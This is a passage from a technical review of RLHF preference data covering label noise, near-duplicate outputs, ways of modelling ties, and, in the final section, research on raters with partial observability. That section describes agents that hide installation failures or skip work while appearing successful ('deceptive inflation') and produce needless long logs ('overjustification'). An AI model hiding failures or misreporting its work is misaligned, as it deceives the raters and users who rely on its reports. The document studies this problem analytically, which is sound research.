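Besides running the choice-swap experiment, Wu tested how increasing the share of wrong labels affects reward models. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Some reward models used DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and others used Gemma 2, with 2 billion. Wu then measured how often each reward model agreed with the original labels on 8,552 other pairs, and how large its margins were.

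Reversing half the labels at random makes each label equally likely to favour either output, whatever the raters originally thought. The ideal margin is then zero, and DeBERTa's margins centred on zero. The share of test pairs on which it was confident and right fell from 39% to almost none, while the share on which it was confident and wrong didn't rise, so random labels had made it less confident without teaching it the opposite preferences.

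At lower rates, the margins shrank much faster than the accuracy. The average margin fell to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa, and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy held up better. The table compares DeBERTa's results with what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for a pair that starts with a margin of 1:

| Labels reversed | Predicted margin | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
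|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 17.4 |

The formula predicts the small change in accuracy that Wu treats as a failure of the standard test. If 73% of raters prefer one output and 30% of labels are reversed, 59% of the labels still favour it. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. The 4.5-point loss from reversing 30% of the labels is not negligible either, since the uncorrupted model was only about 17 points better than chance and lost a quarter of that lead. Wu's practical advice still holds. A developer who tracks only accuracy will notice bad labels late, and the size of the margins gives an earlier warning.

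Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by margin. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of the test pairs. Reversing those with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed its preference on 23%. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do the most harm, which would be a problem because raters are most likely to guess on those pairs.

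That result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters choose one output 52% of the time, reversing every label lowers that to 48%, which hardly changes the best-fitting margin between the two scores. Reversing a 95% preference should harm the model far more. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, but a clear preference with its label reversed should also have a large influence, because it strongly contradicts the scores. The comparison needs repeating on other data. It also exaggerates the effect of guessing, because it reverses every label on the close pairs, while raters who guess get only about half wrong.

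Wrong labels also changed the correlation between length and score. The Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores, rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50%, but the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores.

The figure of 0.39 is still striking, because labels reversed at random half the time contain no preference for length either, so ideally length would have had no weight. The order must have come from somewhere else, such as the language model that the reward model started from or the way it processes long texts. Where the labels contain no preference, the scores may be almost equal, but they still rank the outputs.

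That order matters for best-of-N, a method that generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts with another Gemma model, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and graded the selections with the reward model trained on clean labels. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, but selecting with the model trained on 50% reversed labels didn't improve it, so by this standard that model's selections were no better than random.

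Judged by their own scores, all the reward models seemed to choose better answers as N grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. It is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them. The same applies when the clean model grades its own choices. The clean model also learned from the same raters as the others, so if those raters missed wrong dates, it would not score a corrupted model's choices higher for having correct ones.

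All these experiments used one dataset, HH-RLHF, and reward models much smaller than the ones developers use in products. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the dataset's labels were already wrong before any were reversed. The bigger limitation for this question is that a reversed label is a poor substitute for an error that raters miss. Wu reversed labels on all kinds of pairs, including those where raters saw a clear difference, without regard to length or style. Raters who miss an error may choose between those two outputs by length or style, but their labels on other pairs are unaffected. Real blind spots could therefore do less damage to the reward model as a whole than Wu's reversals and still make it give more weight to surface features.

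### Near copies and the scores of other outputs

Outputs that raters can't tell apart can also change the scores of outputs that look quite different. The explanation comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Halpern and colleagues set out the main result, which is that with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each output, the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their average win rate against the others in the sample. An output's rank therefore depends on which other outputs are in the sample.

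Suppose raters compare three biographies of Curie. A is about her physics, B covers her whole life, and C is about her family. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B wins 90% of its comparisons with C. Now add three near copies of A that differ only in a date nobody checks. Each copy wins half its comparisons with A and with the other copies, and does exactly as well as A against B and C.

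| Sample | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Average win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| A, three near copies of A, B and C | 54% | 50% | 34% |

B gets the highest score in the first sample and A gets it in the second, although no rater has changed their mind. The ranking changes because the second sample compares B with the physics biography four times, and most raters prefer that biography to B.

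This reversal depends on raters having different underlying scores. If they all shared the same scores and their choices differed only through the random error in the Bradley–Terry model, one set of scores would fit every comparison, and in the ideal case adding near copies would change nothing.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding near copies of outputs to the data can change which outputs a reward model scores highest when it is fitted by the standard method. In their example, GPT-4o mini wrote responses to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model fitted to the original data gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near copies, descriptions about art had the highest average score.

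The raters were simulated and the case was built to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to such a prompt would probably mix the topics. But similar outputs are common. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports experiments in which pairs drawn at random for the same prompt gave much the same results as pairs chosen for being similar.

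Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each output by how distinctive it is. Near copies then share roughly the weight one output would have had alone, and in the Paris example the average scores for the three topics stayed about the same after the copies were added. The method uses a numerical measure of text similarity and assumes that raters value similar texts almost equally. That assumption fails when a small change matters. For example, biographies that give 1911 and 1912 as the year of Curie's prize differ by one digit, so the method would treat them as near copies and give little weight to a comparison between them, even if every rater knew the right year.

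## How can ties be collected and modelled?

A developer can force raters to choose, discard ties, count each tie as half a win for both outputs, use a formula that gives ties their own probability, or ask raters how strongly they prefer one output. The same votes can produce very different margins depending on which option the developer uses. Experiments haven't shown that any option reliably gives better models, partly because most of the experiments used ties that no human rater recorded.

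### Forcing, dropping and splitting

Suppose 100 raters compare two biographies: 50 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If the developer forces a choice and the 40 guesses split evenly, A wins by 70 to 30, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry margin is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If raters can declare ties and the developer drops them, A wins by 50 to 10 and the margin is 1.61.

Raters who must choose between two outputs they can't tell apart have to guess, and their guesses may follow length or layout instead of splitting evenly. A forced choice records these guesses as preferences, and the developer can't separate them from real preferences afterwards.

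Some developers discard close pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's raters for the Llama 3 models marked the preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta trained on pairs in the top two categories, treating both the same, and discarded the rest. When each pair has only one label, discarding a tie removes the pair from training, so the developer pays for a judgment it doesn't use.

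To count a tie as half a win, the developer changes the label in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −z × ln σ(m) − (1 − z) × ln σ(−m)

Here m is the margin in favour of A, σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, and z is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and ½ for a tie. In the example, z averages 0.70, so the best margin is 0.85, the same as with even guesses. The half label is less noisy, though, because when a single rater judges a pair and guesses, a forced choice gives one output a full win, while the half label favours neither. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that if labels are right on average, replacing all-or-nothing labels with finer ones leaves the expected loss unchanged and can only lower a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise.

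### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model treat a tie as a third possible result. Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967 and Davidson published another in 1970. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, let a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)). The formulas are:

```
Rao–Kupper:
P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)
P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)
P(tie)    = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

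Davidson:
P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
P(tie)    = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))
```

The parameters θ (at least 1) and ν (at least 0) set how often raters declare ties. If θ is 1 or ν is 0, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both formulas give equal outputs one third each for a win, a loss and a tie, but they diverge as the margin grows:

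| Margin in favour of A | Formula | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Davidson | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

(Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 1.)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the different ideas behind the formulas in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rao and Kupper imagined a rater who perceives the margin with random error and declares a tie if the perceived margin is smaller than a threshold of ln θ, which is 0.69 when θ is 2. This threshold resembles Luce's just noticeable difference, but it applies to a noisy impression, so the rater will sometimes pick a winner between equal outputs and sometimes declare a tie between very unequal ones.

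Davidson wanted ties to leave the Bradley–Terry ratio of wins to losses unchanged. At a margin of 1, A therefore wins 2.72 times as often as B, whatever the value of ν. Under Rao–Kupper with θ = 2, A wins 3.71 times as often at the same margin, because ties replace a larger share of the weaker output's wins.

If raters behave as Davidson assumed, a developer can drop ties without distorting the margin. For the 100 votes on the biographies, Davidson's formula gives a margin of 1.61, the same as dropping the ties. But the Rao–Kupper formula fits the same votes perfectly with θ = 3 and a margin of 1.10. A developer can't tell from the votes on one pair which formula is right, because each formula has two adjustable numbers and can match any split. They would have to check, across many pairs, how quickly ties become rarer as the margin grows.

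### Putting ties into the training loss

As with Bradley–Terry, a reward model's loss for each judgment is the negative natural log of the probability of the recorded result. With Rao–Kupper, the loss for a win by A is −ln σ(m − ln θ), which is low only when the margin m exceeds the threshold ln θ. The loss for a tie is lowest at a margin of zero and rises in both directions.

The formulas differ in how strongly they pull the scores of tied outputs together. The steeper the slope of the loss, the more a training step changes the scores. At a margin of 1, the slope for a tie is 0.42 under Rao–Kupper with θ = 2, 0.23 with the half label and 0.16 under Davidson with ν = 1.

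The same losses work in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates the margin from the policy's own probabilities:

m = τ × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model does, and τ is the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula comes from finding the scores that would make the current policy optimal under the usual RLHF objective.

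A tie in DPO keeps the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities where it was in the starting model, rather than making them equally likely. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write the biography of Curie with the correct year, 1911, as the otherwise identical one with 1912. If training brings the margin to zero, the ratio stays at four to one. With τ at 0.5, a margin of 1 in favour of the correct biography would multiply the ratio by e², or about 7.4, to about 30 to one.

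### Experiments with simulated ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both formulas in DPO, but had no ties from human raters. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they used a model already trained with DPO to calculate the margin between the summaries in each pair, and labelled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt a tie.

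Adding the tied pairs to the training data, with the slightly higher-scoring output labelled as the winner, made ordinary DPO perform worse. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, policies trained on both tied and clear pairs performed about as well as policies trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the starting model. Adding ties didn't clearly raise the best quality the policies could reach.

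Ties had a larger effect on the margins. On new tied translations, the policy trained only on clear pairs had an average margin of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It usually favoured one of two nearly equal translations strongly, but often the one that BLEURT scored slightly lower. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. Classifying pairs by that policy's margins correctly identified 71.7% of tied pairs, up from 33.1%, but the figure for clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%.

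In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated how forced choices affect the margin between two outputs' scores if raters follow the Rao–Kupper formula and guess whenever they would have declared a tie. The guesses shrink the margin by up to ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ). With θ = 5, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true margin of 5 becomes 4.06. Small margins shrink by a larger proportion, so multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't restore the true margins. As with Wu's reversed labels, the problem is hard to detect from accuracy because the same output stays ahead.

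They also tried to reverse the shrinking on HH-RLHF, which has no recorded ties. With θ = 5, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. When they trained a larger, 2.8-billion-parameter model, two AI judges preferred its answers to those of an uncorrected model in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.

To get data with ties, the researchers used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to label whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Voters on Chatbot Arena declare ties far more often, so these AI labels are probably a poor substitute for human ones, even allowing for the differences between the datasets.

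Liu, Ge and Zhu then varied the share of ties in the training data and compared DPO using the Rao–Kupper loss with ordinary DPO, which treats the label on a tied pair as a real preference. The tie-aware model's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when all pairs were ties. They take this as evidence that ties improve the model.

But every margin is zero when DPO training starts, and a tie produces no gradient at a zero margin, so a model trained only on ties should hardly change. It more likely won because ordinary DPO made the other model worse, by teaching it arbitrary preferences between nearly equal answers. Dropping all the ties would also have avoided that harm.

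Researchers still use the Rao–Kupper formula. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses it with θ = 5 in a reward model for generated videos to keep the margins of tied pairs near zero. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) fits it to a tournament between moral arguments and trains a policy on the resulting scores. The method also pulls every score towards a neutral baseline, because an argument that never lost could otherwise get an unlimited score.

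### Recording degrees of preference

The half label extends easily to finer judgments. If "slightly better" counts as z = 0.75, the best margin for that label is ln 3, or 1.10. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the output. They argue that this makes the Rao–Kupper formula unnecessary. A reward model doesn't need to predict ties, and the formula would need another parameter for each extra degree of preference.

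The method assumes that the labels are right on average, even if individual raters are not. The paper compares this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Averaging works only when people's errors cancel out, which they don't when raters all overlook the same thing. The definition also requires raters to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

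To test finer labels, the researchers used a large reward model to estimate the preference probability for each pair and generated labels from these estimates. They then trained small reward models on the labels and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was right on 76.7% of pairs when trained with only wins and losses, 80.2% with a tie option, and 81.0% with two further degrees of preference. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the figures were 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. These results show how much finer labels could help, but they don't show whether human raters can provide them, because the researchers generated labels that were right on average by design.

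*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give a probability for each rating on a scale instead of a single score. The chance that output A beats output B is the chance that A's rating is higher. If both outputs have a 50% chance of a 5 and a 50% chance of a 6, each wins 25% of the time and they tie 50% of the time.

This reward model can also learn from labels of good, normal or bad for each output. Across four model sizes, adding these labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

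### Keeping or dropping close pairs

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and changed only the share of ties, again with simulated labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench:

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
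| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

They conclude that training on some ties improves a reward model. Accuracy rose slightly on pairs from the same dataset, but some RewardBench results improved and others got worse. Reward models trained only on ties failed, because they could fit the data perfectly by giving every output the same score.

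The total number of pairs stayed the same, so the models trained on 75% ties had only 8,192 pairs with a winner. Either the ties made up for the missing winners, or 8,192 pairs with a winner were nearly enough on their own. A developer deciding whether to drop ties faces a different choice, because they would have the same number of pairs with a winner either way.

Ties made a bigger difference to overconfidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues also measured how far each model's probabilities were from the ones used to generate the labels. The Llama model's loss on this test was 1.04 without ties and 0.33 with 25% ties. Always predicting 50% would have given a loss of 0.69, so without ties the model's probabilities were worse than that, even though it usually ranked the outputs correctly.

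Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend removing close pairs. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, calculated its margin on every pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest margins. They then used the new model to train a policy, and had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

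| Policy | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate with large-margin pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

Keeping the pairs with the largest margins usually worked better than keeping the same number at random. The filter also raised DPO's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. The table shows the best of several cut-offs the researchers tried, so it somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Removing too many pairs made the results worse.

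These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. HH-RLHF labels close pairs as wins, so Lin and colleagues compared dropping these pairs with treating them as clear preferences. Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that close pairs did harm when labelled as wins. Neither result shows that dropping a close pair is better than labelling it as a tie.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) made that comparison in *RENEW*, though not with language models or human raters. They trained models to predict what happens next in small grid games. A program compared pairs of predictions and preferred the one closer to the truth. When two predictions were equally far off, the researchers either dropped the pair or labelled it one half. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, keeping ties reduced the error from 0.115 to 0.086 when pairs were chosen uniformly. It raised the error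 from 0.078 to 0.085 when they chose pairs on which the model was uncertain. Results in the other games were similarly mixed, and most differences were within statistical error.

The tied predictions were equally good by the program's standard, so the label of one half was correct, but it made little consistent difference. The training method also matters. In DPO, keeping ties holds the policy near the starting model, which is useful only if the policy would otherwise move too far.

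The filter that Lin and colleagues recommend can also discard careful judgments, because it removes pairs on which the first reward model has a small margin, whatever the raters recorded. If most raters overlook dates, the first model will give dates little weight. It will then have a small margin on a pair that differs only in a date, and the filter will remove that pair even if the rater who judged it had looked up the year.

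### How RewardBench 2 scores equally correct answers

Developers can also test whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. The Ties score in RewardBench 2 is a weighted combination of accuracy and a measure of whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

Malik and colleagues included the second measure because the scores will be used to train a policy. The reward for being correct should be larger than any extra reward for giving one particular correct answer. Otherwise, a policy that is asked for a colour of the rainbow may learn to say "red" every time.

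A reward model can do well on Ties without a tie-aware loss. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the best ones built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. The starting model also mattered. With both datasets, a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, while one built on the version trained to follow instructions scored 76.4.

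AI judges that rate each answer from 1 to 10 can have an advantage on this test. Malik and colleagues found that such judges often give several answers the same rating, and if all the correct answers get a 9, the gap between them is zero. The test also depends on answers that people have already sorted into correct and incorrect. A reward model could do well on questions about colours and still give no weight to the year of Curie's prize.

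### When a tie hides a difference

All the tie-aware losses pull the scores of tied outputs together. This is right if the outputs are equally good, but if the raters missed a difference, it trains the reward model to ignore that difference too.

Take the security verdicts that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues collected from developers: 23% right, 3% wrong and 74% ties. Suppose these were the votes on a single pair. The best margin in favour of the secure program would depend heavily on the method:

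| Treatment of ties | Margin |
|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper, with θ chosen to fit the votes | 1.13 |
| Drop the ties, or use Davidson with ν chosen to fit the votes | 2.04 |

Most of the developers who called a tie probably didn't recognise the vulnerability, so under the half label their ties outweigh the judgements of those who did. The resulting small margin would be a fair summary if the developers who called a tie had judged the vulnerability harmless.

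If every rater calls a tie, training on it with a tie-aware loss erases any correct preference that the reward model already had, just as evenly split guesses would. Dropping the tie leaves that preference unchanged. In DPO, keeping the tie would also counteract any improvement that the policy might gain from other pairs, on which raters did check the dates.

Dropping ties removes a useful correction when the reward model favours the wrong output. Suppose raters mark two biographies as tied, although the longer one gives a wrong year. If the reward model likes length and scores that one higher, training on the tie reduces its lead. However, the loss acts on the whole margin between the two scores, so it can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the right year.

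The right way to treat a tie therefore depends on why the raters called it. A tie-aware loss suits pairs that they checked and found equal, but it is safer to leave out pairs they didn't check until someone has looked up the year. None of these experiments separated ties by the raters' reasons, so they can't show how much treating them differently would help.

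## What can no amount of such feedback reveal?

Even with unlimited judgments and a perfect way of handling ties, a developer can learn only how much raters like what they think happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what follows when raters see only part of what an AI system did and have to guess the rest. Later papers derive related limits from other assumptions, some of which fit ordinary preference pairs better than others.

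### Rewarding what seems to have happened

Suppose an AI agent installs a program, and the rater sees only the log. If the installation works, the log is clean. If it fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent suppresses the message, in which case the log is clean again. The rater values a success at 1, a visible error at 0 and a hidden failure at −1. On seeing a clean log, the rater is 90% confident that the installation worked, so every clean log is worth:

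0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The hidden failure therefore beats the honest error by 0.8, although a rater who knew the facts would rank it lower.

This is a simplified version of an example by Lang and colleagues. In their model, s is everything that happened, O(s) is what the rater sees of it, and G(s) is its true value to the rater. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater gives to some course of events s′ after seeing O(s). The rater acts on the observation return:

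G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater averages the values of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. The success and the hidden failure look the same, so the margin between them is zero, as for any indistinguishable pair in the ideal case. But raters also choose the hidden failure over the visible error about 69% of the time, without overlooking anything in the log.

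With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise it. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time:

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Making the rater more sceptical may not help. Suppose the rater learns that only 60% of the second policy's clean logs are successes, and applies that figure to every clean log. Each clean log is worth 0.2, so suppressing errors earns 0.20 and showing them earns 0.12. The rater ranks the policies correctly only if they think fewer than half of clean logs are successes. At 40%, for example, a clean log is worth −0.2, so showing errors earns −0.12 and suppressing them earns −0.20. Both figures are still far below the true averages, which the rater could get right only by knowing which policy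 produced each log. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

The model applies most directly to agents that do much of their work out of the rater's sight. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that nine raters who saw only an AI system's text could not reliably tell whether it had read files one at a time or in a batch. For a written answer, O(s) must represent what the rater notices, so that all outputs in a cell share one observation.

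Preference pairs add a complication, because the model assigns a value to each output separately, while the rater sees both together. If one biography of Marie Curie dates an event to 1911 and the other dates it to 1912, the rater learns that at least one is wrong, which neither text would reveal alone. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that observers cannot discover a blind spot from their own perceptions of two things that look the same to them, but this theorem likewise applies only when they see the two separately.

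There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect real judgments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected their preferences. It is more doubtful that people average over possibilities as neatly as the model requires, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

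### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater's impression, G_obs, is from the truth, G. The overestimation error is G_obs − G and the underestimation error is G − G_obs, with either counted as zero when it is negative. In the installation example, the rater overestimates a hidden failure by 1.8 and underestimates a success by 0.2.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if it has a larger average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. The policy that suppresses errors meets both conditions. Its average overestimation error is 0.72 (40% of 1.8), compared with zero for the policy that shows errors. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

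A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another if its average underestimation error is smaller but its true value is lower. It gives the rater a better idea of its good work, but gives up too much true value to do so. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

In a second example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a library for it. The attempt works half the time. A success is worth 5 if it leaves no message in the log and 4 if it leaves a long one, which the rater dislikes. A failure always leaves an error message and is worth −1. Skipping NumPy is worth 0 and also leaves no message, so the rater can't distinguish it from a quiet success. The last two columns show how good each policy looks to a rater who thinks that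 a log without a message means success with a probability of 10% or 90%:

| What the agent does | True average value | Rater with 10% trust | Rater with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF with the suspicious rater leads the agent to produce long logs, which is overjustification, while RLHF with the trusting rater leads it to skip the work and still get credit. No fixed level of trust makes the quiet installation rank highest, because skipping the NumPy installation always produces the ambiguous log without risking a visible failure.

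Skipping NumPy meets both definitions when the rater is trusting. The rater overestimates it, but its underestimation error (0 against 0.25) and true value are also lower than the quiet installation's. The formal definition of overjustification therefore covers more than the name suggests.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur when RLHF settles on the wrong policy in this setting. The reason is simple arithmetic:

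average value to the rater = true average value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse. The selected policy must then have more overestimation than the best one, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation makes it a case of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation makes it a case of overjustification.

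The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest observation return. It also requires that no policy that looks best to the rater is truly best. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

RLHF doesn't always go wrong under these assumptions. In the original version of the installation example, a success always leaves a message, so a clean log means the agent either skipped the task or hid a failure. A success is worth 10, skipping 0 and a visible failure −5. Under one of the paper's penalties, a hidden failure is worth −6. If the installation is likely enough to work, RLHF then finds the right policy once raters think more than 83% of clean logs hide a failure.

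If the installation has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the agent should not attempt it. But as long as success is possible, RLHF does not lead to that policy, however suspicious the raters are. If they are trusting, the agent tries the installation and hides any failure, and if they are very suspicious, it tries openly, because a visible failure looks better to them than a clean log.

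### Values that fit the same choices

Standard RLHF treats raters' choices as if they had seen everything. A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for that, but might still be unable to recover their values. In the first installation example, with a visible error fixed at 0, the choices reveal only that:

0.9 × value of success + 0.1 × value of hidden failure = 0.8

The true values, 1 and −1, fit this equation, but so do 2 and −10, 0.8 and 0.8, and 0 and 8. Raters with any of these values would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so even ten million comparisons could not reveal which values the raters hold. A developer whose reward model happened to learn 0 and 8 would train the policy to fail and hide the failure.

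Lang and colleagues call the changes in value that leave every choice probability the same the *ambiguity*. Apart from adding a constant to everything, a change D belongs to it if it meets two conditions. The first is that it averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, for every observation o:

sum over all s of B(s | o) × D(s) = 0

Adding 1 to a success and subtracting 9 from a hidden failure meets this condition, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 is zero. The second condition is that D is a sum of rewards for the individual states the agent passes through, because the model assumes that true values have this form.

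When no change except zero meets both conditions, unlimited feedback determines the true values, up to a constant. This happens in the NumPy example. Raters can compare an agent that tries to install NumPy before Python, which fails visibly, with one that does nothing. Their choices show that the error lowers the value by 1. Because rewards add up, the same error must also lower the value by 1 after Python is installed. If a visible failure there is worth −1, skipping NumPy must be worth 0. A suspicious rater values the ambiguous log at 0.5 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it came from a quiet success. The developer can therefore infer that a quiet success is worth 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, even though no rater could ever identify one.

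Lang and colleagues used simulated raters to test RLHF that takes the raters' beliefs into account. They tried it in four settings, two for each of their examples, and it found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth setting, the agent still hid its errors. They also constructed a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

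The correction also requires accurate assumptions about the raters' beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in these assumptions cause only small errors in the recovered values. But a developer who assumed 5% trust instead of 10% in the NumPy example would value a quiet success at 10, twice its true value.

For ordinary written answers, the second condition usually helps little. A rater judges a finished biography as a whole, and if each version can have any value, two versions in the same cell always leave an ambiguity. Removing that ambiguity requires some assumption about what different outputs have in common.

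### Modelling beliefs about features

One such assumption is that people value outputs for a limited number of features. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the theory for this case. Its example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters rewarded the hand for staying in front of the ball, because on video this looked like grasping. A developer who knew that those raters believed the hand was grasping the ball could attribute the reward to grasping instead of to the hand's position.

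In this model, the true value of an output is the sum, over all features, of the amount of each feature multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater judges the output by the same formula, but with the amounts they believe are there.

Suppose raters value correct dates at 2 and headings at 0.5. They think that a biography with headings has a 90% chance of correct dates, and one without headings 60%. They then prefer the biography with headings by a margin of 0.5 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.1, and an ordinary reward model would attribute all of it to the headings. Knowing the raters' beliefs isn't enough to divide the 1.1 between headings and dates. But suppose the developer adds pairs without headings in which raters have looked up the dates and found that only one biography has them right. The margin on those pairs is 2, so dates account for 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, of the original margin,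 and headings for the remaining 0.5.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity. This holds, for instance, if raters' beliefs vary enough across observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. The developer's model can replace the true model, even without using the rater's own concepts, if it is complete and can represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

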